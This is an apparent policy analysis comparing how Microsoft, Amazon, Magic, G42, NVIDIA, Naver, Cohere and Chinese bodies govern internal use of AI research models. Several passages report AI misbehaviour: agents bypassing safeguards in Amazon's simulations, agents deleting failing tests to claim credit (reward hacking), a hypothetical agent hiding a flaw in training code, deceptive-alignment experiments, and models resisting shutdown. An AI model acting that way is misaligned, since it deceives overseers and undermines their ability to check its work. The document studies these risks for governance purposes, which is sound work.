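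Microsoft added loss of control to its list of tracked capabilities in 2026 but set no levels for it, because the company is still researching how to test for it. Microsoft also removed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning from its list of example safeguards. This monitoring is one of the few safeguards in either version of the framework that would help with agents working on Microsoft's own code.

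In September 2026 Microsoft addressed reasoning again in a draft code of conduct, which bars the company's in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026) opened the draft to public consultation and limited it to MAI models, which Microsoft builds itself. Rules about a model's behaviour should apply wherever the model runs, so they could make internal use safer, but they wouldn't limit how much research Microsoft could assign to a model that followed them.

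### How the companies test, and what they have published

Microsoft begins with public benchmarks of six general abilities, including software engineering, planning and tool use. It prefers tests on which the best models typically score below 70%, so there is room to see progress. A model that shows frontier capabilities then gets the deeper assessment, in which staff try to bring out its full ability by fine-tuning it, connecting it to tools or having several copies work together. Microsoft doesn't name a test for autonomy or a score that separates one level from the next.

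Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification, but appears not to have published one for advanced autonomy. According to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), its MAI Code 2 model reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A published rating would show whether Microsoft considers such a model High, and therefore how it interprets "the vast majority of coding tasks".

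Amazon has published more. It tested Nova Premier, its most capable model in mid-2025, on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks in which an agent gets unfinished code, a goal and limited computing power. In one task, the agent had to repair a language model with a deliberately corrupted table of word representations. It worked out much of the model's structure from error messages, then submitted a version that crashed. In another, it rebuilt a model using only a short list of permitted operations, but did not improve on the starting model's performance.

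METR reviewed transcripts of six tasks and found that every solution was either broken or clearly worse than the reference solution. This is good evidence that Nova Premier was far from able to replace Amazon's researchers.

Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of a model worked together or competed on a research goal. Other models then judged whether the copies had used tools unsafely or bypassed safeguards.

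| Model | Agents flagged for review | Simulations with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro (older) | 17.4% | 33% |
| Nova Premier | 32.2% | 56% |

Flags were nearly twice as common in the more capable model. Amazon concluded that none of the behaviour crossed its thresholds. However, its threshold for AI research concerns what a model can do without people, and ignoring a safety rule would hardly count towards that. For a company planning to run many agents on its own systems, the rise in flags would probably matter more than how far the model is from full automation. METR also noted that Amazon's safety filters were on during some of the trials, and recommended repeating those trials with the filters off in case they had masked the model's capabilities.

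Amazon's next report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), described three tasks instead of giving RE-Bench scores. Nova 2.0 Lite failed the repair task because it tried to copy in parts of the wrong size. It sped up a training script after some trial and error. In the third task, it designed a series of models but overlooked the need to train them. METR again agreed that the model was below the threshold.

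Amazon comes closest to addressing internal use in that report, where METR states that Amazon gave it information that put an upper limit on the delay between the model's first internal use and its public release. METR said this made it more confident that the test results did not severely understate the risk. Amazon didn't publish the length of the delay, and its framework sets no maximum.

Both reports concern models that are now much less capable than the leading ones. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released the weights of a stronger model, and *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026) compares it with the best closed models.

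| Benchmark | Ergo | Best closed model in Amazon's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AI SWE: Amazon's private software engineering test | 65.4% | Claude Opus 5.5, 85.3% |
| Ultra Long Horizon: another private Amazon test | 20.5% | Claude Fable 5.2, 72.6% |
| FrontierML: a public machine-learning test | 24.5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 57.5 |

A model that fails four in five of the long tasks is clearly not replacing Amazon's researchers, although these results don't test it against Amazon's threshold. Amazon has promised to publish information about safety evaluations with each frontier model launch. That matters more for Ergo than for the Nova models, because once people have downloaded Ergo's weights, Amazon can't recall them or make users keep its filters on.

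### Models that other companies built

The same comparison shows that the models most able to speed up Amazon's research may not be Amazon's own. Amazon's framework covers only "frontier models developed by Amazon". In its report to the OECD, Amazon says it builds and uses AI across many of its businesses, but the report covers only the Nova models. If Amazon's engineers used Claude Opus 5.5 to design the next Ergo, no threshold in the framework would apply to that work, no matter how much of it the model did.

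Microsoft has long relied on outside models too. In its response to the UK's 2023 AI summit, Microsoft (2023) said it worked closely with OpenAI on frontier models. Its 2026 framework covers another company's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computation used to train the original. When Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, it assumes 10²⁵ operations, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

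That is a lot of fine-tuning, so a team could adapt a bought model lightly, give it tools and access to Microsoft's code, and run thousands of copies without triggering a test under the framework. Microsoft's general AI governance programme would still apply, but it doesn't use these thresholds. The company that sold the model would have tested it before release, probably without knowing how Microsoft would use it.

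### The test case at each company

Under Microsoft's framework, the research model in the test case would probably be High, since it can do most of a research engineer's work, and most of that work is coding. It would not be Critical while people still did the rest of the work. Microsoft would have to review it and add safeguards before deploying it. If internal use doesn't count as deployment, the thousands of copies could keep working in the meantime.

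Copies of the model that are doing research might have to stop if Microsoft then found that it couldn't reduce the risk. Microsoft doesn't limit its promise to pause "development" to the model that caused the problem, and copies designing a successor are arguably doing development. Microsoft would then have to stop both their research and the successor's training. If the promise covers only the original model, the pause would apply only to training that had already finished. Microsoft names the executives who approve a deployment but doesn't say who would order a pause.

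At Amazon, the model would be below the threshold because the company would still need human researchers. Amazon could keep running the copies and train the successor. It could also release the model without the extra safeguards required above the threshold.

If a later version did replace the last researchers, the testing team would report this to the head of the model development team, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Amazon would then hold back the release until it had adequate safeguards, but its framework would not stop the company from using the model internally. Any condition on that use would have to come from the EU's Code, which both companies have signed.

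## Magic, NVIDIA, G42, Naver and Cohere

Magic, an American start-up building an AI software engineer, wrote the only one of these five frameworks that names automated AI research as a danger. It also promised that if its tests for dangerous capabilities aren't ready in time, it will stop developing its models until the tests are ready. None of the larger companies discussed so far has made this promise. G42 and the chipmaker NVIDIA both provide for a pause in development, on looser terms. The frameworks of Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, have no such provision.

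| | Does it cover AI research? | Strongest response | Words on internal access | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | Yes, with an illustrative level | Pause development | Automatic detection of misuse "may also apply" | 2024 |
| G42 | No | Pause further work on the model's capabilities | Access to the most sensitive models needs more than one person | February 2025 |
| NVIDIA | No | Pause development "when necessary" | Only "essential personnel" get the weights at first | August 2025 |
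| Naver | No | In 2024, no deployment; in 2026, an impact assessment before launch | None | July 2026 |
| Cohere | No | Keep the product from customers | Tighter limits on access to unreleased weights | February 2025 |

### Magic: no tests, no further development

Magic's AGI Readiness Policy covers hacking, AI research, models that copy themselves and, potentially, biological weapons. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Under the policy, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a model is dangerous at AI research if it can effectively replace high-level machine-learning researchers or if it causes "a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling". Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods.

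The acceleration test makes this definition broader than Amazon's, which requires a model to replace human researchers altogether. Under Magic's definition, a model could qualify if thousands of copies of it made research much faster, even if people still chose the experiments. But Magic doesn't say how much acceleration counts as dramatic, and it calls its levels illustrative.

Magic had not yet developed detailed tests for these dangers when it wrote the policy, so it chose a substitute that was easy to measure. The substitute is LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of problems from programming contests, and the trigger is a score above 50% at the end of a training run. If the benchmark had 400 problems, a model that solved 200 would trigger nothing. A model that solved 201 would set off these steps:

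1. The engineering team tells Magic's leaders and board of directors.
2. Magic adds a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before substantial further development or public release.
3. If it has not developed adequate tests by then, it will "halt further model development" until they are ready.
4. If the risk in any area passes a "red line", Magic applies safeguards. In the worst case it delays or pauses development until it has mitigated or contained the capability.

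The third step is unusual because it makes missing tests a reason to stop. OpenAI's halt clause applies only once the company concludes that a model is Critical, so a company that tests late or badly can carry on. The weakness of Magic's clause is that the company checks the score only when a run ends, so a long run could take a model from 40% to 80% without a pause.

The best models soon scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported 65.9% for R1, whose weights anyone can download. Scores from different months aren't strictly comparable, because the benchmark keeps adding new problems, but METR's measurements clearly show that models have kept improving since then. Any competitive coding model in late 2026 should easily pass Magic's trigger.

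A competitive model would by now have passed the trigger, so if Magic has one, it should already have its full tests and safeguards in place. In December 2025 METR was still quoting the original trigger, along with a promise to publish the full set of safeguards later. Outsiders can't tell whether Magic's models haven't reached 50%, the company has done the work without publishing it, or it has missed its own deadline.

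Magic's policy also lets it raise the mark if public evidence shows that models above it can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. The change needs the board's approval and advice from outside experts. The long public availability of models like R1 might count as such evidence. But it would be weak evidence about the risk of a company running thousands of copies on its own research, because most people who download a model don't have the computing power to do that.

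It isn't clear whether Magic still trains frontier models. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, says on an undated page that the company trains them to automate "AI research and code generation". In December 2025, however, METR grouped Magic with companies that had not yet trained and deployed a frontier model.

The research model in the test case would pass the 50% mark. Without adequate tests, Magic would have to stop developing models, and the wording is broad enough to cover a successor. Whether the copies could keep working depends on whether designing a successor counts as "model development". If the tests were ready and showed a dramatic acceleration, Magic would have to apply safeguards, but pause only in the worst case. The safeguards Magic describes are conditions for making a model widely available. For use by its own staff, Magic says only that automatic detection "may" apply.

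### G42: a pause that depends on security

G42 (2025) announced its framework on 6 February 2025. The company watches for two dangerous capabilities: help with biological weapons and offensive hacking. G42's summary lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions". Each capability threshold requires a level of protection against misuse and a level against theft.

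| Level | Protection against misuse | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | No special measures; G42 might release the weights |
| 2 | Even a determined user can't reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Criminals and hostile organisations are highly unlikely to get the weights |
| 3 | Withstands sophisticated attempts to get round the safeguards | Withstands state-backed attempts to steal the weights or key research secrets |
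| 4 | Withstands state-backed attempts to get round the safeguards | Withstands state-backed attempts to steal the weights |

The top two levels of security are almost the same, and level 3 even protects more, since it includes research secrets.

G42 pauses work on a model's capabilities only if protection against theft falls short. If protection against misuse falls short, it just restricts deployment. This makes sense for a model that could help make biological weapons, which does little damage if nobody outside the company can reach it. But a model that speeds up AI research has its effect inside the company, and protecting it from theft doesn't change that.

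G42 also limits its misuse levels to "products deployed externally", so they don't apply to its own staff. At security level 3, it requires more than one person to approve access, which might slow down a team that wants to work directly with the weights.

G42 bases much of its testing on other companies' results. If another company's model is definitely below a threshold and a G42 model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks, G42 presumes that its model is below the threshold too. This saves a smaller developer a lot of work, and it is reasonable as long as the benchmarks measure the danger in question.

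In the test case, the model's skill at AI research would not cross any G42 threshold. A model that good at software might well cross the hacking threshold, and G42 would then have to secure the weights or pause further work on the model. Once G42 had secured the weights, it could keep running the copies and train the successor.

G42 still offered the framework for download in May 2026, with no sign of a newer version. METR grouped G42 with Magic among companies that had not yet trained and deployed a frontier model.

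### NVIDIA: rules for models it says it isn't building

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) states that NVIDIA has no frontier models under development. It defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced models in existence, so a model that only equalled a rival's best would not count.

NVIDIA rates every AI product from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three becomes the product's rating. An agent that acts without a user's approval gets a 5, as does a model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities. An independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, must approve a detailed risk assessment for products rated 5, while the head of the business unit approves it for products rated 4.

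For each hazard, staff then calculate a score between 1 and 64:

**Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)**

Suppose they worry that a research agent will hide a flaw in the training code. They might give this a low probability (2), permanent effects (2) and a rapid onset (1), and treat it as a hidden fault (2) that could appear anywhere at random (2). The score is 2 × (2 + 1) × (2 + 2) = 24. If a monitor made such flaws easy to detect, the detectability score would fall from 2 to 0.5 and the total to 15.

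The formula rewards monitoring, which is useful for internal agents. But it measures severity by how long the harm lasts and how fast it starts, with no separate term for how many people it affects, so a permanent but minor harm could score as high as a permanent catastrophe. NVIDIA also doesn't name a score at which work must stop. It refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" and gives its risk teams authority to intervene in development timelines, but doesn't say what would make a pause necessary.

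Simkin and colleagues list four hazards that frontier models may present: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. They don't include AI research, but one of their suggested safeguards fits it well. Restricting a model's ability to set itself new sub-goals or carry out long tasks would remove most of what makes a research agent useful.

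If NVIDIA had the model in the test case, the thousands of autonomous copies would probably start at level 5. NVIDIA could lower the rating to 4 by testing the model for a well-defined use, such as work on a single codebase, and technically confining it to that use. The decision would then pass from an independent committee to the head of a business unit, who might also be the person who needs the model's results. The rule that limits access to the weights to essential personnel would apply only if the model was better than any other existing model.

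NVIDIA does not appear to have replaced this text, which has applied since August 2025.

### Naver: from testing models to testing services

Naver (2024) published its first framework on 17 June 2024 and divided the dangers into misuse and loss of control. It defined loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species" and aimed to test frontier models for it every three months. It would test sooner if performance rose sixfold, using computing power as a guide to performance.

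Steady growth would hardly ever trigger the early test, since a sixfold rise every three months is almost 1,300-fold in a year. The rule would matter mainly when a much larger model replaced an old one between two quarterly dates.

Naver did not say what result would count as a failure or how it would respond to one. It set firm responses only for misuse. It would delay deploying a general-purpose system that needed more safeguards. It would release a special-purpose system only to authorised users if the need for safeguards was low, and would not deploy it if the need was high. None of these responses restricted training or Naver's own use.

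Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (7 July 2026) builds only on the misuse half of the earlier framework. It drops loss of control, the quarterly tests and the instruction not to deploy. Naver now rates each service by its field, its breadth of use and its likely impact on people's safety, economic interests and equal treatment. The strictest response, for high-impact services in sensitive fields, is an impact assessment before launch and continued testing afterwards. Naver checks whether a service meets its safety standards but doesn't say it will withhold one that fails.

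Naver says it made the change because its products now combine several models, some from other companies, and because the same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another. Edaily, a South Korean news outlet, describes the change as a move away from a single standard based on performance. Naver's argument is a good one for a company whose main business is consumer services, but it doesn't explain why Naver had to give up testing the models for loss of control, which it could have kept doing as well.

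Naver still develops its own models but does not claim in the new framework that they are at the frontier. Under the 2024 version, Naver would have tested the research model in the test case every three months, with no stated consequence. Under the 2026 version, Naver might not assess a model that serves no users, because the assessment process begins with planning a service.

### Cohere: only risks with evidence behind them

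Cohere set no capability thresholds. When it announced its framework on 11 February 2025, it said it would focus on real-world risks that are "known, measured, or observable" and assess them in the context of its customers' work (Cohere, 2025). According to METR, the framework covers malicious uses, such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs, such as illegal discrimination and insecure code.

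The case for this approach starts with who uses the models. A bank that screens loan applications with a Cohere model could already break discrimination law, and Cohere can test for that risk. It has much less to measure for a catastrophe that has never happened. Customers also control much of the setting in which the models run. Cohere (2025) describes private deployments on a customer's own systems, where Cohere has no access to the data or the computers.

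Thresholds exist for dangers nobody has observed yet, so a company that waits for evidence has no plan ready when it finds some. Private deployments make this problem worse because Cohere can't monitor them for misuse and has to rely on the customer.

Cohere's principle would also justify a longer list of risks today than it did in early 2025. OpenAI's models broke into another company in July 2026, and METR measured faster AI research at Anthropic in October. Both risks are now observable, so Cohere could add them without abandoning its approach. It called its framework a first version and promised updates, but does not appear to have published any.

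Only the framework's strict limits on who can access unreleased weights would affect the research model in the test case. Cohere's chief scientist decides whether a product is ready for customers, and this model would have no customers. But Cohere has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so if the model were large enough to fall under the Code, the company would have to judge its risks acceptable before using it.

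### Developers with no published framework

Ten months after the deadline, METR's December 2025 list included only ten of the sixteen companies that had promised in Seoul to publish a framework. The other six were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai.

Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI, three well-known American start-ups that did not sign in Seoul, are also missing from the list. Any of these companies could have published a framework during 2026, but there is no clear public evidence that Mistral or the three start-ups have.

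Unlike the start-ups, Mistral has signed the whole EU Code, so it must write a framework for the AI Office if it has a model large enough to fall under the Code. The public may see little of that framework.

The start-ups may have no such duty. California and New York require a framework only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a young company can train a very capable model with investors' money long before it earns that much. This gap matters most for Safe Superintelligence, which said at its founding in 2024 that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. A company with that plan could run the research model in the test case for years without customers, without a release that conditions could apply to, and without a published promise about how it uses the model.

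## Chinese developers and the Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, wrote China's most detailed frontier safety framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later. No company has to follow the framework, but under its terms a developer may have to restrict development, release or both if a model crosses the highest threshold. The framework also covers "uncontrolled AI R&D", but the laboratory's latest experiments on that danger test how agents pick up bad habits, not how much a model speeds up research. Among China's leading developers, only Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is known to have helped write a framework, and that document is about releasing model weights.

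### Yellow lines and red lines

*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) takes its name from the diagonal on a graph of safety against capability, along which the two rise together. The paper set out the red and yellow lines that the framework uses. A red line marks an unacceptable danger, and a yellow line is an earlier warning that a system may be approaching it. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while those above it would face stricter checks. The paper presented this approach as an addition to policies such as Anthropic's.

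The lines create three zones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document for models with downloadable weights, describes these zones.

| Zone | Where the model stands | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Apply standard measures |
| Yellow | Past the yellow line but not the red one | Add safeguards and get authorisation |
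| Red | Past a red line | Take extraordinary measures, "such as development and deployment restrictions" |

The red zone therefore covers development, but it isn't clear that development and public release both have to stop. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the consequence in the first version as possible restrictions on further development "or" public release. A developer could keep training a red-zone model, withhold it from the public, and claim to have followed that rule. Development could also be restricted without being stopped, for example by requiring a second signature before each training run.

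Version 2.0 sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, according to Tse and colleagues. They don't list AI research separately, so it presumably comes under loss of control.

The yellow-zone measures are mostly about customers. Tse and colleagues list identity checks on users, filters on the inputs and outputs of models that customers reach online, and oversight of where and how models run. Identity checks would do little about a company's own engineers, whom it already knows. Oversight of where models run could cover internal use if a company chose to apply it that way.

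The Shanghai framework is meant as an example for developers to adopt. No regulator enforces it, and no company has promised to follow it.

### Experiments on uncontrolled AI R&D

Shanghai AI Laboratory tests other developers' models against its own red and yellow lines. Its first technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven kinds of risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the lower, yellow line for uncontrolled AI R&D. The laboratory called the risk manageable "under current deployment conditions". This qualification is important because running thousands of copies of a model inside a company's own training systems would be very different.

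Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the work in February 2026 with *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They selected 13 models available by the end of January. Eight came from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. The other five, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came from American companies. None came from DeepSeek.

They put three experiments under uncontrolled AI R&D:

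- **Deceptive alignment:** whether a model appears to share its developers' goal during development while secretly pursuing another.
- **Misevolution:** whether an agent becomes less safe as it builds up memories and tools.
- **Agents in a community:** whether agents running on OpenClaw, a software package for personal AI agents, change for the worse after reading what other agents post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

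The update focused on misevolution, which can happen in two ways. An agent may delete a failing test, get credit for finishing the task and save a note about what worked. The next time it is stuck, it reads the note and repeats the trick. This is reward hacking, or getting the score without doing the work. An agent may also write or download a tool with a security flaw and keep using it in later tasks, where the flaw does more damage.

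Liu and colleagues found that reward hacking and the reuse of unsafe tools persisted at "non-negligible levels". Reminding the agents about safety or adding constraints to their instructions gave only superficial protection. More reassuringly, taking part in the Moltbook social network did not seem to make the agents less safe, but reading and writing posts there is a fairly mild test. An agent that works on training code gets rewarded for results, which gives it a much stronger incentive to learn shortcuts.

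The misevolution result is directly relevant to internal use. If thousands of copies of a model share a memory and a tool library, one copy's bad shortcut can spread to all of them, and an instruction to be careful probably won't prevent it.

Liu and colleagues found that when 1–5% of a model's training examples were flawed, the model could become dishonest in unrelated areas. A research model might well prepare training data for its successor. If 1% of the examples were bad, a reviewer who checked 100 at random would have about a 37% chance of missing them all. At 5%, the chance would be under 1%. Removing some of the bad examples helped only slightly, so the reviewer would need to catch nearly all of them.

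None of the three experiments on AI R&D measures whether a model can do a researcher's job or how fast research goes with its help. OpenAI and Meta base their thresholds on those two measures, and SpaceXAI tests for the first. As with xAI's honesty test, a model could do well in all three experiments and still double the pace of its developer's work.

The results are also dated. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that risk indices on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In May it had found that protection against misuse was improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

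### What the companies have signed and published

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve frameworks, none of them from a Chinese company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared eight developers. It named a framework for each of the five American ones and none for DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba's cloud division.

| Company | Published framework | Signed in Seoul | Other steps by late 2026 |
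|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Co-wrote one for open-weight models, November 2026 | Yes | Delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights |
| MiniMax | None known | Yes, after the summit | Staff contributed to an international report on frontier AI |
| Alibaba | None known | No | The same |
| Tencent | None known | No | The same |
| ByteDance | None known | No | A new safety department |
| DeepSeek | None known | No | Work on reducing reward hacking by agents |
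| Moonshot | None known | No | Curbs on the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks |

Zhipu's document came 21 months after the Seoul deadline of February 2025, and MiniMax does not appear to have published one.

More Chinese companies have signed the AI Safety Commitments of December 2024, a domestic pledge organised by an industry alliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu were among the first signatories. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, released an expanded version with several partners. *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (Wang, 2025) reported that the additions covered international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing to put the promises into practice.

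In the new passage on frontier risks, signatories promise to assess how people might abuse AI systems in frontier fields and to "prevent potential risks of their abuse in high-risk scenarios". That covers a criminal who uses a model to write malware. It would be a stretch to apply it to a company that uses its own model to build a better one, because using a model that follows instructions in this way isn't abuse.

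Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to a more demanding text, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). For dangers that would be widespread and hard to reverse, including loss of control over highly autonomous systems, the report recommends setting capability thresholds in advance, testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and keeping the means to roll a system back or shut it down. But the recommendations are tied to deployment, and the report states that it doesn't represent the position of any contributor's employer.

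### Zhipu's framework for open weights

Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI and Zhipu. They wrote their framework for developers in general and phrased much of it as recommendations, so even Zhipu has not clearly promised to follow it.

They reason that nobody can recall downloaded weights, and that anyone with enough skill can remove the safety training, sometimes with only a handful of examples. A developer should therefore judge a model by the most dangerous version a well-resourced group could make from it, and test this by attacking its own model before release. A capability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open model than in one available only through the company's servers.

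The decision then depends on where people will run the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society could absorb the damage. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together outweigh the fourth. The framework calls this a holistic judgement and gives no formula or score for it.

In the yellow zone, a developer can release a model in stages or give access only to vetted researchers. In the red zone, the response is "suspension of release" until the developer has evaluated the model again. The framework mentions restrictions on development when it introduces the zones, but its table of decisions includes none.

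The document on releasing weights deliberately leaves loss of control out of the risks it analyses, citing a lack of substantial evidence that release makes it worse. That is a fair reason in a document about release, but the omission creates an inconsistency. A model enters the red zone by crossing any of the red lines in version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, and those include loss of control. A developer would have to hold back a model that crossed that line, but the document gives no guidance on how to assess it.

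The amount of testing also depends on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model well below them needs only lighter checks, because it adds little to what people can already get. The framework recommends that developers periodically review the total risk, in case small increases add up. The comparison with closed models would be misleading for internal use, because a model can trail the best ones and still do most of the research at the company that built it.

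Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 is the best example of the approach in practice. On 14 August 2026 the company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model first. Delaying a launch over a dangerous capability is a real precaution for a commercial developer, but this delay applied only to outsiders' access to the weights. A week earlier OpenAI had responded to a similar concern by pausing some of its own work with Astra.

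### Official guidance on loss of control

Chinese officials have paid more attention to the development stage than the companies' documents suggest. TC260, the national committee that drafts cybersecurity standards, released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

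TC260 writes in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself through recursive self-improvement. It warns that the speed and direction of progress might go beyond what people can foresee and control, a concern similar to the one behind OpenAI's self-improvement category. TC260 also makes preventing loss of control one of its five principles. Its safety guidelines for model research and development are separate from those for deploying, operating and using AI applications, so the guidance applies before release.

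Carnegie Endowment (2025) described version 2.0 as non-binding guidance but thought it might preview future standards and perhaps regulations. TC260 also calls promoting AI innovation the first priority, so a developer could cite the same text as a reason to continue.

President Xi Jinping spoke about the risk of losing control of AI at the World AI Conference in July 2026. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert commentary, called this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. It also cautioned that the remark doesn't show that China's leaders mean the same thing by the term as alignment researchers do.

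Chinese law requires little of developers in this area. An article on AI added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 commits the government to support research and improve oversight but creates no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an institute of AI governance, has said that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that, on Zhang's account, the rules depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Reporting could matter a great deal for internal use, since officials might learn of a research model that the public knew nothing about, but it relies on researchers to recognise the danger and speak up.

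### The test case in Shanghai and at Zhipu

If a company had adopted the Shanghai framework, the research model in the test case would fall within an area the framework names. Whether it crossed the yellow line would depend on how the company tested it. If the company ran experiments like those of February 2026, a model that stayed honest and learned no bad shortcuts might remain in the green zone, and its thousands of copies could keep working. In the yellow zone, the company would need extra safeguards and someone's authorisation before proceeding, and this could be a real check on internal use. In the red zone, the company could restrict further development, or it could keep the model off the market and argue that this was enough.

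Zhipu's framework would have almost no effect on the same model while it was unreleased. Zhipu could run the copies and train the successor, and put off its worst-case tests until it wanted to publish the weights. If it published them, any organisation with enough computing power could run thousands of copies of its own.

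## What outside assessors found, and the arguments over binding internal use

Three organisations have compared frontier safety frameworks. None graded the rules on internal use separately, but all three looked at promises to stop, and two found that companies keep wide freedom to decide whether to stop. One also asked when outside testing takes place, and OpenAI answered that many of its teams were already using the model before the outside tests finished. The case for binding rules on internal use starts from these findings. The main objections concern competitors, learning and measurement, and the replies to them depend heavily on whether an outsider can check what a company does with its own models.

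### Three ways to assess a framework

The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* sorts passages from twelve documents under nine headings and records which companies have something under each, without grading the frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, but only five both cover AI research and have conditions for halting development.

| | Has conditions for halting development | Has none |
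|---|---|---|
| Covers AI research | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon |
| Does not cover it | G42, Meta, NVIDIA | Cohere, Naver, xAI |

A count like this gives weak and strong clauses equal weight, so OpenAI's halt clause gets the same tick as Microsoft's firmer promise to pause. The table is also out of date, because Meta added a test for AI research in April 2026.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The team also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score of an imaginary company that matched the best performer on every criterion.

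| Dimension | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment: safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation: how much risk is too much | 28% | 17% |

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the low marks partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The individual findings are more useful than the totals. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

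The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, assessed whole companies in its *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They used evidence from up to 3 June 2026, including survey responses from five of the companies. On a scale where an A+ is 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65.

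The survey distinguished development access, where only the teams testing or improving a model can use it, from broad deployment, where many teams use it for their normal work. OpenAI said that outside safety tests finished after broad deployment had begun. It may well have run its own tests earlier. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use begins.

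### Where the assessors agree, and what a score cannot show

SaferAI and the institute both found that some commitments had weakened over time, that companies had tied their standards to what competitors do, and that few companies had independent oversight of safety decisions. The institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. The agreement between the two assessments is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess the frameworks, though the institute's own reviewers gave the grades.

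METR listed version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework among those with conditions for halting development, but the institute found that it contained no commitment to put work on hold. According to the institute, the company had written that it "would" do so in the first version and that it "may" do so in the second. Because the two assessors disagreed, a simple count of halt clauses may be unreliable.

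Documents also change faster than assessments. The institute's grading sheets used xAI's framework of August 2025, which xAI had replaced in December.

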